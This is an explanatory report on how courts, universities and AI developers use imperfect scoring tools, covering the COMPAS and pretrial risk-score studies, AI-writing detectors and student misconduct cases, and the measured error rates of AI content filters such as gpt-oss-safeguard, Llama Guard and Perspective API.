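Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the limit in a separate opinion, writing that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. The distinction makes sense as law, but it is hard to check in practice. The sentencing judge said afterwards that the sentence would have been exactly the same without the score, and the supreme court accepted that COMPAS had received "little or no weight". The judge may well have been right, but people are bad at judging how much advice has influenced them, and no appeal court can rerun a sentencing without the score.

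Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted a stronger requirement, that judges explain on the record the tool's relevance, strengths and weaknesses. She also revealed that the justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers at the hearing how COMPAS worked, and got few answers. Northpointe had an obvious financial interest, but it was the only party that knew how the tool worked, and the court had refused to accept its written submission.

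There is no clear evidence about whether the warnings changed any sentences, and the court did not arrange a study. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar defendants sentenced before and after July 2016, or vary the warning at random. The best-known field studies of risk scores mostly concern bail, and they examine the effect of the score, not of a warning. Loomis's own case is one discouraging example, because the earlier warning did not stop a prosecutor and a judge from citing the score in arguments about prison.

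When a court lets a tool stay in use with warnings, the seller can advertise the ruling. After this one, ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) reported that COMPAS scores would need warning labels. The developer, equivant, subtitled its announcement, *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, "Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing", though the announcement also quoted the court's condition that judges observe the limits and cautions.

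### How judges used the scores

Kentucky made pretrial risk scores mandatory in 2011, partly to reduce the number of people in jail awaiting trial. The Intercept (2020) reports that in the months after the change, the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, with a larger increase among those the tool rated low or moderate risk. By the start of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. Megan Stevenson, a law professor who studied the results in 2018, said that judges "were going back to their prior ways".

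No change to the tool explained this. Judges could override it, and they did so more often over time. Anyone evaluating the reform in its first six months would have called it a success. The main lesson of Stevenson and Doleac (2018), a policy brief that also covers Virginia, is that the effects of risk scores "depend crucially on how judges use them".

Other research suggests that judges sometimes use a score to support a decision they already favour. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) draws on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts. In bail hearings, the judges used scores selectively to justify punitive decisions, which helped them manage heavy caseloads and public scrutiny. Garrett and Monahan, in *Judging Risk*, found that judges' use of risk assessment varied greatly and that the judges surveyed were divided about it.

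This behaviour complicates the formula for wrongful actions, which uses a single value of r for every flag. If decision-makers act on flags that confirm their suspicions and ignore the rest, r will be high for people they already distrust. The average r could be low even if one group of innocent people faced most of the harm.

### The Dane County trial

The best evidence on how a score affects decisions comes from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. It tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses age and nine facts about criminal history to score the risk that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A second formula combines these scores with local policy to recommend either cash bail or a "signature bond", which lets the person go without paying.

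From mid-2017 until the end of 2019, the court commissioners who handled first hearings saw the PSA in a randomly selected half of cases. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), in all cases they had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and defence lawyers sometimes described the defendant's job, family and ties to the area.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared the recommendations with the commissioners' decisions, using interim data from 1,891 cases.

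| | Without seeing the PSA | After seeing the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that differed from the recommendation | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| Released without payment when the PSA advised cash bail | 57% | 48% |
| Cash bail when the PSA advised release without payment | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail overall | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The commissioners' decisions moved only slightly closer to the PSA's recommendations. Even when they could see its recommendations for cash bail, they overrode nearly half of them. By contrast, the students in Skitka's simulator followed about two thirds of the aid's wrong instructions. The commissioners were also generally more lenient than the tool, which differs from the pattern in the interviews.

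Measuring whether the PSA improved these decisions is hard. Researchers can observe whether a person released without payment then committed a crime, which would make the release a mistake. But they can't know what a person given cash bail would have done if released without payment. This is called the selective labels problem, and it affects most studies of bail.

Randomisation lets researchers calculate the difference in errors between the two halves of the trial without knowing the error rate in either. Both halves should contain the same share of people who would offend if released without payment. Suppose that 20% of all cases in one half end in such a release followed by an offence, compared with 22% in the other. In the first half, judges must then have imposed cash bail on more of the would-be offenders, by a margin equal to 2% of all cases, even though nobody can identify those people.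 The same reasoning applies to people who would not have offended.

Using this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA did not significantly improve the accuracy of the commissioners' decisions. They also estimated that, for missed court dates and violent crime, following the tool automatically would have produced significantly more errors than leaving the decision to people. In particular, it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would not have offended.

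*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results, which are similar. Among people who scored five out of six for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner saw the PSA, compared with 58% when the commissioner did not. Yet 28% of defendants in the PSA half committed a new crime before their case ended, compared with 27% in the other half, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

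Danser and colleagues offer two likely explanations. First, the PSA separated high-risk from low-risk people only weakly in Dane County, where defendants with quite different scores missed court at similar rates. Second, the bail decision mattered less than people had assumed. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave after one bail decision but not after another, so even a perfect score could not have achieved much by changing those decisions.

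The researchers conclude that the PSA did no harm, which is fair for the outcomes they measured. But someone who had to pay several hundred dollars because of a weak score might disagree, since the payment did not visibly reduce crime.

### When a supporter withdraws

The Pretrial Justice Institute, a nonprofit that had promoted risk scores as an alternative to cash bail, announced in February 2020 that it could no longer support them. It now believed that tools built on arrest and conviction records would carry racial inequality into new decisions. The institute objected to the whole approach, so a more accurate score from the same records would not have satisfied it.

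The institute's withdrawal had less immediate effect than a developer's might have, because the institute did not run the software and courts did not need its permission to continue using it. Some researchers still think the tools can improve. *Triage Score* (2026) uses another randomised trial of the PSA to evaluate the score and look for better versions. This work depends on evidence from judges using the tool, which is the kind of evidence that defenders of release hope to obtain.

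### Judges without a score

When a court stops using a bad risk score, someone still has to decide whom to release, and that person will base the prediction on experience, intuition or habit. Law360's *Risk Assessment Tools Are Not A Failed 'Minority Report'* defends the tools by arguing that no human is an expert predictor and that carefully analysed data is far better than a gut feeling. The Loomis court similarly noted that many criminal justice decisions rest on no tested facts.

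Good evidence supports this reply. In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on hundreds of thousands of New York City arrests and compared its predictions with judges' bail decisions. They estimated that following the model could reduce crime by defendants awaiting trial by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. To deal with the selective labels problem, they used the fact that some judges release many more people than others.

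Victoria Angelova and colleagues later studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better, which suggests that a few judges notice something useful that isn't in the data.

The Dane County result points the other way. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated what a sophisticated model could achieve if courts followed it, while the trial tested a simple formula that courts had adopted and that its users could ignore. Even when judges are poor predictors, the tool a court buys can be no better.

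The argument from human error therefore supports testing a tool against the people it would assist, in the place where they would use it, and does not excuse a developer from running that test. The polygraph would do badly in the test if an agency used it to dismiss loyal employees whom a background check would have cleared, but the National Research Council found no alternative that had yet outperformed it at detecting lies.

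### How far the comparison with free software goes

The history of these tools supports one of the critics' main fears about public release. Institutions kept using the polygraph for screening after a scientific committee had published its limitations in detail, and courts began using a risk score built for corrections departments in sentencing. When a tool answers a question that an institution has to settle, the institution may keep using it despite evidence of its errors, out of convenience, habit or a wish to appear decisive. An AI-text detector could spread through universities in the same way.

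The evidence gives less support to the idea that users will do whatever a tool recommends. Kentucky's judges followed their risk scores less over time, and Dane County's commissioners overrode many of theirs. Professionals with independent information and the authority to disagree do not simply defer to a score. A lecturer with one suspicious essay and no drafts has far less information than a commissioner with a police affidavit and two lawyers present.

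A polygraph test requires a trained examiner and takes hours, which limits how many people an agency can test. But anyone can run a free detector on thousands of essays in an afternoon.

A bail score also differs from a flag on an essay because it predicts what someone will do, which nobody can check on the day of the hearing. Whether a student wrote an essay is already settled, so a false flag is easier to correct if the student learns about it and somebody is willing to investigate. Loomis had a lawyer, a copy of his scores and two levels of court above the one that sentenced him. Someone who downloads a free tool has no obligation to give the person being judged a lawyer, a copy of the score or an appeal.

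One advantage of public release is that anyone can examine a detector whose developer has published its weights, whereas neither Loomis's lawyers nor the justices could inspect the COMPAS formula. ProPublica still managed to test COMPAS, because its reporters could get the scores under Florida's public-records law and learn from court files what happened next. Universities rarely publish their detectors' results or the outcomes of misconduct cases. Without those records, outsiders who have the software can measure how often it errs in a test, but they cannot tell how many students its errors have harmed.

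## Universities and AI-writing detectors

Washington State University has published some of the records that most universities keep private. In February 2026 its provost's office cancelled the AI-writing detector it had been buying from Turnitin, a company best known for plagiarism software. The office told instructors how many assignments the detector had checked and how some of the misconduct cases had ended. *Turnitin user agreement changes postponed after Higher Education sector backlash* (Carrillo, 2026) reports that Turnitin's products serve more than 71 million students and, by one count, 98% of UK universities. Universities that use these products can leave the AI detector switched off.

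*When the Algorithm Is Wrong* (Sever, 2026) reports that Turnitin has warned universities not to treat its AI score as proof of misconduct or find a student responsible on the score alone. Washington State had already written similar advice into its own rules, so its experience offers some evidence of whether a warning works once an institution has made it a rule.

### From score to hearing

Many lecturers first knew Turnitin as a plagiarism checker. A plagiarism report shows where the copied words came from, so the lecturer, the student and a panel can compare the two texts. An AI detector gives a score with no source to compare the student's text with, as the law firm Steptoe's *AI And Plagiarism in Higher Education* (2026) explains.

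Universities name their offices differently, but a case usually goes through these stages:

| Stage | Who acts | Who sees the score |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The lecturer, or software that checks every submission | The lecturer |
| Suspicion | The lecturer, who may question the student, lower the mark or file a report | The lecturer, and the student if the lecturer shares it |
| Report | An integrity officer or committee chair | That official |
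| Finding | The officer, a committee or a hearing board | The decision-makers, and the student if the rules give access to the evidence |
| Appeal | A reviewer inside the university | The reviewer |

The lecturer already suspects cheating, and may have marked the essay down, before the student learns of the detector's score. Officials who later review the case depend on what the lecturer chose to include in the report.

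### Washington State's estimate

The memo to instructors, *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* (Davis, 2026), says Turnitin analysed 148,547 assessments at the university in the autumn of 2024. Turnitin claims a false positive rate of 1 to 2%. Bill Davis, the vice provost, calculated that even at 1%, the detector had probably flagged about 1,485 assessments that students had written themselves.

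That calculation treats every assessment as human-written. Davis should first have multiplied the number of assessments by 1 − b, where b is the base rate. Nobody knows b for Washington State, but two possible values give a range:

| Share of assessments that AI wrote | False flags at a 1% rate | False flags at a 2% rate |
|---|---|---|
| None, as the memo assumes | 1,485 | 2,971 |
| 10% | 1,337 | 2,674 |
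| 50% | 743 | 1,485 |

Vanderbilt's earlier estimate of 750 false flags has the same flaw. The corrected figures still count against the detector, because even the lowest one in the table means hundreds of false flags in one term. Uncertainty about the false positive rate matters as much as uncertainty about how many students used AI.

Davis did not estimate how many flags were right. If AI wrote 10% of the assessments and the detector caught 80% of those, it would have flagged about 11,900 correctly, and about 90% of all its flags would have been right. An instructor could then reasonably consider the detector dependable. But if everyone acted on every flag, the university could still make false accusations over more than a thousand assessments in a term.

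Between 2023 and 2025, 33% of the hearing boards' AI-related cases ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the detector's result was the only evidence. This figure is a rough measure of how often instructors brought cases that the university's rules did not support. It is not an error rate for Turnitin, because the boards decided only that a score could not prove AI use, and some of those students may have used AI. The share was probably higher among cases that began with a score, since some of the other cases presumably involved no detector.

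The rule against relying on a score alone therefore protected students at the hearing, but it did not stop instructors from accusing them. Davis describes "growing distress and anger" among students over false accusations. Asking each instructor for other evidence before a case went forward would have spared these students a hearing. The memo gives the percentage without the number of cases, and the boards' records would probably not include a student who accepted a lower mark without contesting it. That makes it impossible to calculate r, the share of flags on which instructors acted without other evidence.

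Davis also objected that instructors could see the detector's output but students could not, so students did not know when to offer drafts or explain an unusual style in advance. Showing students their scores before they submitted would have let them do so, but it would also have made the detector easier to evade.

### What instructors lost

Some instructors objected to the cancellation. A post on the faculty's forum, published with a reply as WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, complained that the university had made the change mid-semester and without warning. The post also pointed out that the university already prohibited the use that Davis criticised. Some instructors had treated a flag as a reason to look further, for example by comparing an essay with the student's earlier work, and would now have to find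 suspicious essays without flags.

The post asked how the university had collected its evidence of student distress, how representative that evidence was, and whether some departments produced more complaints than others. It also said the university was buying and promoting AI products while giving instructors little help identifying their misuse. Instructors who teach online or assign a lot of writing cannot easily switch to supervised exams.

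The Senate replied that the subscription's renewal date had determined the timing, but agreed that instructors should have had more notice. Davis told the Senate that most comparable universities avoided these detectors because of false positives and the resulting complaints. The Senate also said in its reply that instructors generally did not rely on a detector alone. That can be true even though a detector's flag was the only evidence in a third of the hearing cases, because most flags never lead to a hearing.

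The instructors had a good argument. Washington State could have kept the detector and enforced its rule earlier, but someone would have had to review the evidence in every case. Cancelling the subscription was simpler, but it did not remove detectors from the university. The forum post says all detection software is prohibited, while the memo says only that the university endorses none of it and will not accept a detector as the sole support for a case. An instructor can still paste an essay into a free detector, and the free one in the Chicago tests was far less accurate than the commercial ones. Fewer instructors will probably use detectors now, but those who do may get worse results.

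Instructors without a detector also make mistakes. Davis cites a study in which even expert readers wrongly attributed at least 4% of human writing to AI. If AI had written a tenth of the assessments and instructors had wrongly suspected 4% of the rest, about 5,300 honest assessments would have come under suspicion in one term. The real number would be lower because most instructors do not read every essay looking for AI. Davis sensibly concludes that suspicion alone cannot establish misconduct either.

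### Newby v. Adelphi University

On 28 January 2026 a New York judge annulled Adelphi University's finding that a first-year student, Orion Newby, had used AI to write an essay. The ruling, *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), describes the case from the detector's score to the appeal.

A tutor in the university's support programme helped Newby, who is autistic, with the essay. His professor gave it a zero on 17 November 2024 and met him three days later to ask whether he had used Grammarly, a writing aid with AI features, to write it. According to Newby's petition, he denied this. According to the professor's report, Newby said that he had used Grammarly but that AI had not fabricated the essay. Both accounts could be true if Newby used Grammarly only to correct spelling and grammar.

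The professor filed a misconduct report the same day, citing a Turnitin score of 100%. Newby objected in writing and cited two other detectors his parents had tried, which put the chance of AI authorship at 0%. On 3 December the university's integrity officer sent Newby a notice that the professor had found him responsible. The officer ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop or lose the ability to register for classes.

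The professor had expected the officer's team to examine the evidence and reach its own decision. He told Newby in an email that "their system defaults you as responsible unless you contest the claim again". The professor and the officer each seem to have treated the other as the one who had decided the case. Newby appealed on 5 December, and the same officer rejected the appeal two days later, writing that a group of faculty had reviewed the report and found the evidence sufficient.

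Newsday reports that Adelphi defended Turnitin as "reliable, accurate and an important tool." The university also defended the professor, who it said had considered the essay's content as well as the detector's score and had drawn on ten years of full-time teaching.

Justice Randy Sue Marber nevertheless found that the decision had no valid basis, because the professor's email had undermined his accusation. She also found that Adelphi had broken its own rules. It had not let Newby consult an adviser of his choice, and the officer had not considered the results from the other two detectors. Letting the officer hear an appeal against his own decision made the right of appeal meaningless. She ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record.

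She did not decide who wrote the essay or how accurate Turnitin is. The other detectors' results were weak evidence of innocence, since detectors often miss AI text, but a panel that accepted one detector's score had no good reason to ignore two others. American courts have rarely overturned universities' decisions on academic integrity. Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* (2026) suggests that this case was different because the dispute was much more about what had happened than about what counts as a violation.

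### The Yale case

Yale's guidance for teachers says that controlling AI writing through detection technology "is not feasible" and that the university has not enabled Turnitin's AI detector. Nesenoff & Miltenberg's *John Doe v. Yale University* (2025), the complaint in a lawsuit by the executive MBA student Thierry Rignol, quotes this guidance. A professor had run some of Rignol's exam answers through GPTZero, which the professor could use even if Yale did not supply a detector.

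The case began before anyone used GPTZero, when a teaching assistant noticed that Rignol's exam was 30 pages long and almost all the others were under 20, according to extracts from a court ruling in Libertarian Guide's *No Preliminary Injunction for Yale MBA Student Suing Over Discipline*. Besides GPTZero's scores, the professor reported that at least one answer overlapped substantially with ChatGPT's, and that Rignol had done relatively badly on the question where AI was least helpful. He also questioned whether anyone could have written so much polished text in four hours, but said he had not investigated this.

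Yale then repeatedly asked Rignol for the Word document behind the PDF he had submitted. He explained only at his hearing in November 2024 that he had written it in Apple's Pages. eDiscovery Today's *The Yale AI-Cheating Dispute That Turned into a Big Lawsuit* (2026) recounts that the school's Honor Committee suspended him for a year for "not being forthcoming" and later gave him an F for breaking the exam rules. According to the court's summary, the school concluded that he had used AI, but Rignol argues in his complaint that the committee never made such a finding.

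Rignol also alleges that officials pressed him to confess, showed him evidence only after the original hearing date, and discriminated against him as a non-native speaker. His lawyers cite OpenAI's withdrawal of its 2023 classifier as evidence that AI-writing detectors are unreliable. A developer that withdraws a detector can therefore help people accused on the basis of a different one, though the withdrawal is weak evidence of the other detector's accuracy or inaccuracy.

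No court has decided whether Yale treated Rignol fairly. In May 2025, Judge Sarah Russell refused to reinstate him while the case continued because he had not shown that he would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. In November, she paused the exchange of evidence while she considered Yale's request to dismiss the suit, according to Law360's *Rignol v. Yale University et al* (2025). By August 2026, the suit had grown to 13 counts and 125 docket entries, and it appeared to be far from trial.

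A student who sues to clear their name may also have to be publicly identified as someone accused of cheating. Poets & Quants' *Judge Denies Injunction in Yale EMBA Student’s AI-Linked Suspension* reports that Russell refused to let Rignol sue anonymously, writing that potential embarrassment alone did not justify it.

It is hard to tell how much GPTZero contributed to the penalties, because the professor had other grounds and the suspension was officially for Rignol's conduct during the inquiry. The case shows more clearly that a lecturer can use a publicly available detector even after the university has declined to buy one and published its reasons.

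### Accusations without a detector

Some disputes over AI cheating involve no detector. The University of Minnesota expelled a doctoral student, Haishan Yang, after faculty concluded that he had used AI in an exam. They relied on differences between his answers and his earlier writing, and on ideas in the answers that the course had not covered. A federal court dismissed his suit in October 2025. According to Steptoe, the court found that he had received detailed notice of the allegations, had an advocate, and had been able to present evidence and appeal. A state appeals court has also upheld the university's decision, Sever reports.

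A University of Michigan student alleges that her instructor mistook her formal, meticulous style for AI writing. Her complaint names no detector. GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026) reports that it describes a "circular methodology", in which the instructor gave an AI model the student's outline and then treated the resemblance between the model's text and her essay as proof. If so, the test was badly designed, because two texts based on the same outline will probably share much of their content whoever writes them. The court denied her a preliminary injunction in May 2026. Reason's *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026) reports that she, too, must sue under her own name.

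Newby overturned an order to attend a workshop, while Yang failed to overturn an expulsion. The courts reviewed how the universities had reached their decisions, so neither result shows whether either student had used AI. A handful of lawsuits is also poor evidence of how often lecturers accuse honest students, since most students cannot afford to sue or may not think a lower mark is worth the trouble.

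### Universities that dropped detectors, and some that kept them

Other universities have made the same decision as Washington State. The University of Waterloo in Canada switched off Turnitin's AI detector in September 2025. Its *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) cites research on the unreliability of AI detectors and on their bias against students whose first language is not English. The studies of unreliability date from 2023 and 2024, so they may not describe the best detectors now on sale.

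Singapore's Nanyang Technological University (NTU) announced in August 2026 that it would also stop using an AI detector from 2027. It will not rely on AI probability scores as evidence of misconduct, according to CNA's *NTU to stop using 'fundamentally unreliable' AI detector from 2027* (2026). NTU's guidance to staff, in its *Policies & Guidelines*, lists frequent false positives and misses, bias against non-native writing, and how easily students can evade detection by paraphrasing. Evasion is now the strongest of these objections, because leading commercial detectors seldom flag purely human writing but some humanizers still defeat them.

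Ten days later, the Singapore University of Social Sciences dropped its detector too, according to CNA's *SUSS drops AI detector as more Singapore universities question reliability* (2026). Three other Singapore universities use no detectors. Singapore Management University has kept its detectors but says it uses them as "one input among several" and "never as the sole basis" for finding misconduct.

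South African universities are similarly divided. Mashabane (2026), in *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools*, surveyed nine of them:

| University | Policy in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cape Town | Switched its detector off in October 2025 |
| Stellenbosch | Stopped using Turnitin's AI detector at the end of 2025 |
| Free State | Ending all use from 1 July 2026 |
| Witwatersrand | Has never used one, but would reconsider if accuracy improved enough |
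| North-West | Uses results as an initial indicator that lecturers must verify |
| Nelson Mandela, Vaal | Treat results as supporting information only |
| Johannesburg | Uses detectors selectively, with human review |
| Unisa | Requires academics and then a committee to review results before a disciplinary case |

The student council at the University of the Free State says it proposed the change because the detector was flagging work students had written themselves, OFM reports. Hanelie Adendorff of Stellenbosch University warned instead that detectors create "an enforcement illusion", in which a university believes it is controlling AI use when it mostly is not. Reducing false positives would not remove this false assurance.

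North-West University has more confidence in the technology, citing accuracy above 98% and a false positive rate below 1%. Washington State used almost the same false positive rate to argue for cancellation. The two universities mainly disagree about whether lecturers will verify a flag. North-West expects them to, while Washington State had seen many fail to.

Unisa's procedure comes closest to fixing the weakness at Washington State. Academics review the detector's output before they refer a case, and a committee validates the report before it reaches the disciplinary office. But a reviewer who sees only the score can add little, and the officer at Adelphi said several faculty members had reviewed Newby's case. The review has to include the student's account and some evidence that does not come from a detector.

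Universities that give up detectors generally plan to change how they assess students, with supervised exams, oral presentations or marks for successive drafts. The Straits Times' *Fuss over AI detectors in university assessments is unnecessary* (2026) argues that a new system of assessment matters more than a forensic inspection of one essay. Such changes would reduce the need to guess who wrote a text, but they take staff time and are hardest to make in the online and writing-heavy courses that worried Washington State's instructors. AFP's *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026) observes that chatbots have made large-scale cheating easier than ever. A university that drops its detector before changing its assignments may accuse fewer honest students but also catch fewer cheats.

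Universities also leave Turnitin for reasons unrelated to accuracy, so not every departure is evidence about false accusations. Southampton decided not to renew its contract because of concern that the company would use students' work to train AI, according to Times Higher Education's *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students’ work to train AI*. Turnitin denied using student work to train its composition tool, Turnitin Clarity, but said it might use anonymised submissions to improve its detection and assessment tools.

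### Errors, procedures and better detectors

University procedures probably caused most of the avoidable harm in these cases. At Washington State, a false positive became a formal accusation when an instructor reported it with no other evidence. At Adelphi, a detector score of 100% led to a finding of guilt, although the professor thought someone else would decide whether the student was guilty. Either university could have prevented the harm without changing the software.

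The detector's errors still matter, because even a careful procedure burdens the people it clears. If the detector flags 1,337 honest assessments in one term, and every instructor responds properly by asking for drafts, the students who wrote them still have to account for themselves, which will be hard for those who kept no drafts. Turnitin added to the problem by choosing to report scores to instructors and not to students, and a figure such as 100% looks conclusive whatever advice accompanies it.

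A more accurate detector would greatly reduce false flags. Suppose Washington State had used one with a false positive rate of 0.03%, the highest rate still plausible for Pangram after its test on old web pages. If AI had written a tenth of the assessments, false flags would have fallen from 1,337 to about 40. If the detector caught 80% of the AI-written work, those 40 would be hard to find among nearly 12,000 correct flags.

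These students might each be worse off than those Turnitin flags today. A hearing board that knew the figures would have good statistical reason to think each of them guilty, and might demand much stronger evidence of innocence. Instructors might also stop looking for other evidence.

Whether a flag on an AI-polished essay is evidence of cheating depends on the rules, so a more accurate detector would not settle the question. According to Sever, most American colleges and universities still have no campus-wide policy on AI and leave instructors and departments to make their own rules. Two students in different courses could therefore use AI in the same way and receive equally accurate flags, but only one might face a misconduct charge.

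## Filters, audit tools and lie detectors for AI models

AI laboratories publish tools for testing the safety of AI models, as well as filters that screen messages for harmful content. The users are mostly software developers and researchers, who tend to know more about error rates than a lecturer does. But a developer often hopes for a clean result, because it clears the way to release a product, so false assurance is usually a bigger danger here than false accusation. A falsely accused student usually finds out and can object, whereas nobody may notice that a test has wrongly cleared a model until the model does some damage.

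### Open content filters

A content filter checks whether a user's message or a model's answer breaks a set of rules. Meta's Llama Guard, released in 2023, is a language model trained to label messages as safe or unsafe under a fixed list of risks. Many later filters work similarly.

OpenAI took a different approach with gpt-oss-safeguard, whose weights it published in October 2025. A developer writes a policy in ordinary language, such as a games forum's rule about posts that discuss cheating, and gives the filter the policy and the message to check. The filter reasons through the policy in writing before reaching a verdict. The developer can change the rules by editing the policy, whereas a traditional classifier has to be retrained because it learns from thousands of labelled examples instead of the rules themselves.

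OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) names two limits of the new filter. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform it, and it needs too much time and computing power to check everything on a large platform. In its own products, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content that might be dangerous, then reviews only that content with a reasoning filter. A developer who uses gpt-oss-safeguard alone has only one layer of that system.

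OpenAI said it was releasing the filter "to receive feedback from the research and safety community", much the same reason it gave for its 2023 text classifier. ROOST, which helped test the filter, welcomed it in its launch post, *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*, as a shared resource that "can never be withdrawn or rolled back". That permanence protects developers who build on the filter, but it also means OpenAI cannot recall the copies if someone finds a serious fault.

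### Filter errors by topic and language

Users of OpenAI's filter write their own rules, so no single error rate describes it. Independent researchers were able to measure several of its error rates partly because OpenAI published the weights.

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers, including specialised filters and general-purpose models told to act as filters. None of the three researchers sells filters. They note that an earlier comparison came from a vendor whose own products topped most of its categories. In content moderation, the best systems caught 93% to 96% of harmful material and raised few false alarms. The test material was clearly harmful or harmless, so the systems would probably do worse on borderline cases.

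A filter can also miss types of harm it wasn't designed to detect. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested four specialised filters, and all of them wrongly flagged fewer harmless texts than the average general-purpose model, which flagged about a third. But one of the four, Google's ShieldGemma, has a policy that covers only four types of harm, and it missed most of the harmful content in a broader test set. A developer who looked only at its false alarm rate would overestimate its reliability.

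In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a harder test from AI laws and guidelines in 13 language settings, writing the material directly in each language instead of translating it from English. The "harder" requests add local context and more complicated wording, and the answers are deliberately borderline. The researchers also built their own filter, BabelGuard.

| | gpt-oss-safeguard (smaller version) | Llama Guard 4 | BabelGuard (larger version) |
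|---|---|---|---|
| Simple harmful requests missed | 6% | 70% | 1% |
| Harder harmful requests missed | 28% | 84% | 3% |
| Harmful answers missed | 56% | 97% | 51% |
| Simple harmless requests flagged | 27% | 4% | 6% |
| Harder harmless requests flagged | 0% | 1% | 19% |
| Harmless answers flagged | 0% | 13% | 0% |

The comparison favours BabelGuard, because Zhao and colleagues trained it on other material from the same collection. It disadvantages Llama Guard 4, which had to use its own list of risks, while the other two filters received the relevant rule with each message. Some of the misses are also debatable, since human annotators agreed with the labels only 81.6% of the time. Still, the same OpenAI filter missed 6% of one kind of harmful material and 56% of another, so a developer cannot assume that a filter's error rate on one task will hold on another.

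OpenAI knew little about how well its filter worked in other languages. It tested the model's multilingual performance in ordinary chat, and OpenAI noted that this did not directly assess how well it classifies content under a policy. Researchers at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, and a local university have since helped to fill that gap. Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Localization*, tested 13 filters on the same 1,341 examples in Singlish (Singapore's English-based creole), Chinese, Malay and Tamil. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful texts caught with the share of flags that are right:

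F1 = (2 × PPV × TPR) / (PPV + TPR)

The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard's scores ranged from 76.7% in Tamil to 86.6% in Chinese. Llama Guard 4 scored highest in Tamil (73.8%) and lowest in Chinese (54.2%). Amazon's filter scored 66.5% in Singlish and under 1% in both Chinese and Tamil.

About 77% of the examples are harmful, so a filter that flagged every text would get an F1 score of about 87%, higher than the average score of any of the 13 filters. These F1 scores are therefore a poor measure of how often the filters flag harmless speech. Chua and colleagues give the example of "jump down MRT track", a Singlish phrase that people in Singapore commonly use to express frustration. Most of the filters treated it as a serious sign of self-harm.

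Misses are harder to notice than false alarms, which annoy users, who may complain. Suppose a chatbot receives a million messages a day, one in a thousand is harmful, and its filter catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The filter would let through 50 harmful messages a day, or about one in 20,000 of the messages that pass. If it caught only 44%, as gpt-oss-safeguard did with the harmful answers in the table above, it would let through 560. To estimate the misses, the developer would have to check a random sample of unflagged messages, and at a rate of one in 20,000, a reviewer might read for weeks before finding any.

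### Perspective API

Google's Perspective API has been public for almost ten years, long enough to show what can happen when researchers and companies come to depend on a free safety tool. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017, and publishers such as the New York Times used it to moderate comments. It scores text from 0 to 1 for toxicity. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reports that the tool handled 500 million requests a day at its peak.

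Jigsaw itself found one bias in early tests of Perspective, which scored harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic simply for naming an identity. Jigsaw published the problem and held a public competition on it, which few commercial developers would do. Outside researchers later found that Perspective disproportionately flagged African-American English and reclaimed slurs, while missing some hatred directed at marginalised groups. In one comparison, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97.

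Jigsaw retrained the model over the years without providing version numbers or a full list of changes, so outsiders could not tell which complaints it had dealt with. They also could not trace the dialect bias to its source, because Jigsaw had not documented who labelled the training examples. When researchers rescored a standard collection of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark, so a language model could move up or down without being altered.

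The scores were also easy to misread because Jigsaw scaled them as if half of all comments were toxic. On a forum where 5% of comments are toxic, a score of 0.7 would mean only about an 11% chance of toxicity, even if it were an accurate probability under Jigsaw's assumption.

Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman says in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all used Perspective to help evaluate their models' output and remove harmful text from training data. Hartmann and colleagues point out that this can be circular. If a developer deletes training text that Perspective wrongly flags, the model learns less from people who write that way, and grading the model with Perspective cannot reveal the loss. They do not measure how much this has affected any current model.

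Perspective will close on 31 December 2026, and nobody will be able to repeat an old measurement after that. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool, and offers no direct help with moving to another. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts and asked Jigsaw to release its models and labelling guidelines. If Jigsaw had published the model weights, the research could have continued after the closure.

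They also acknowledge that Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw disclosed so much about it. A competitor's tool may have fewer known faults only because the competitor let fewer people examine it.

### Automated audits with Petri

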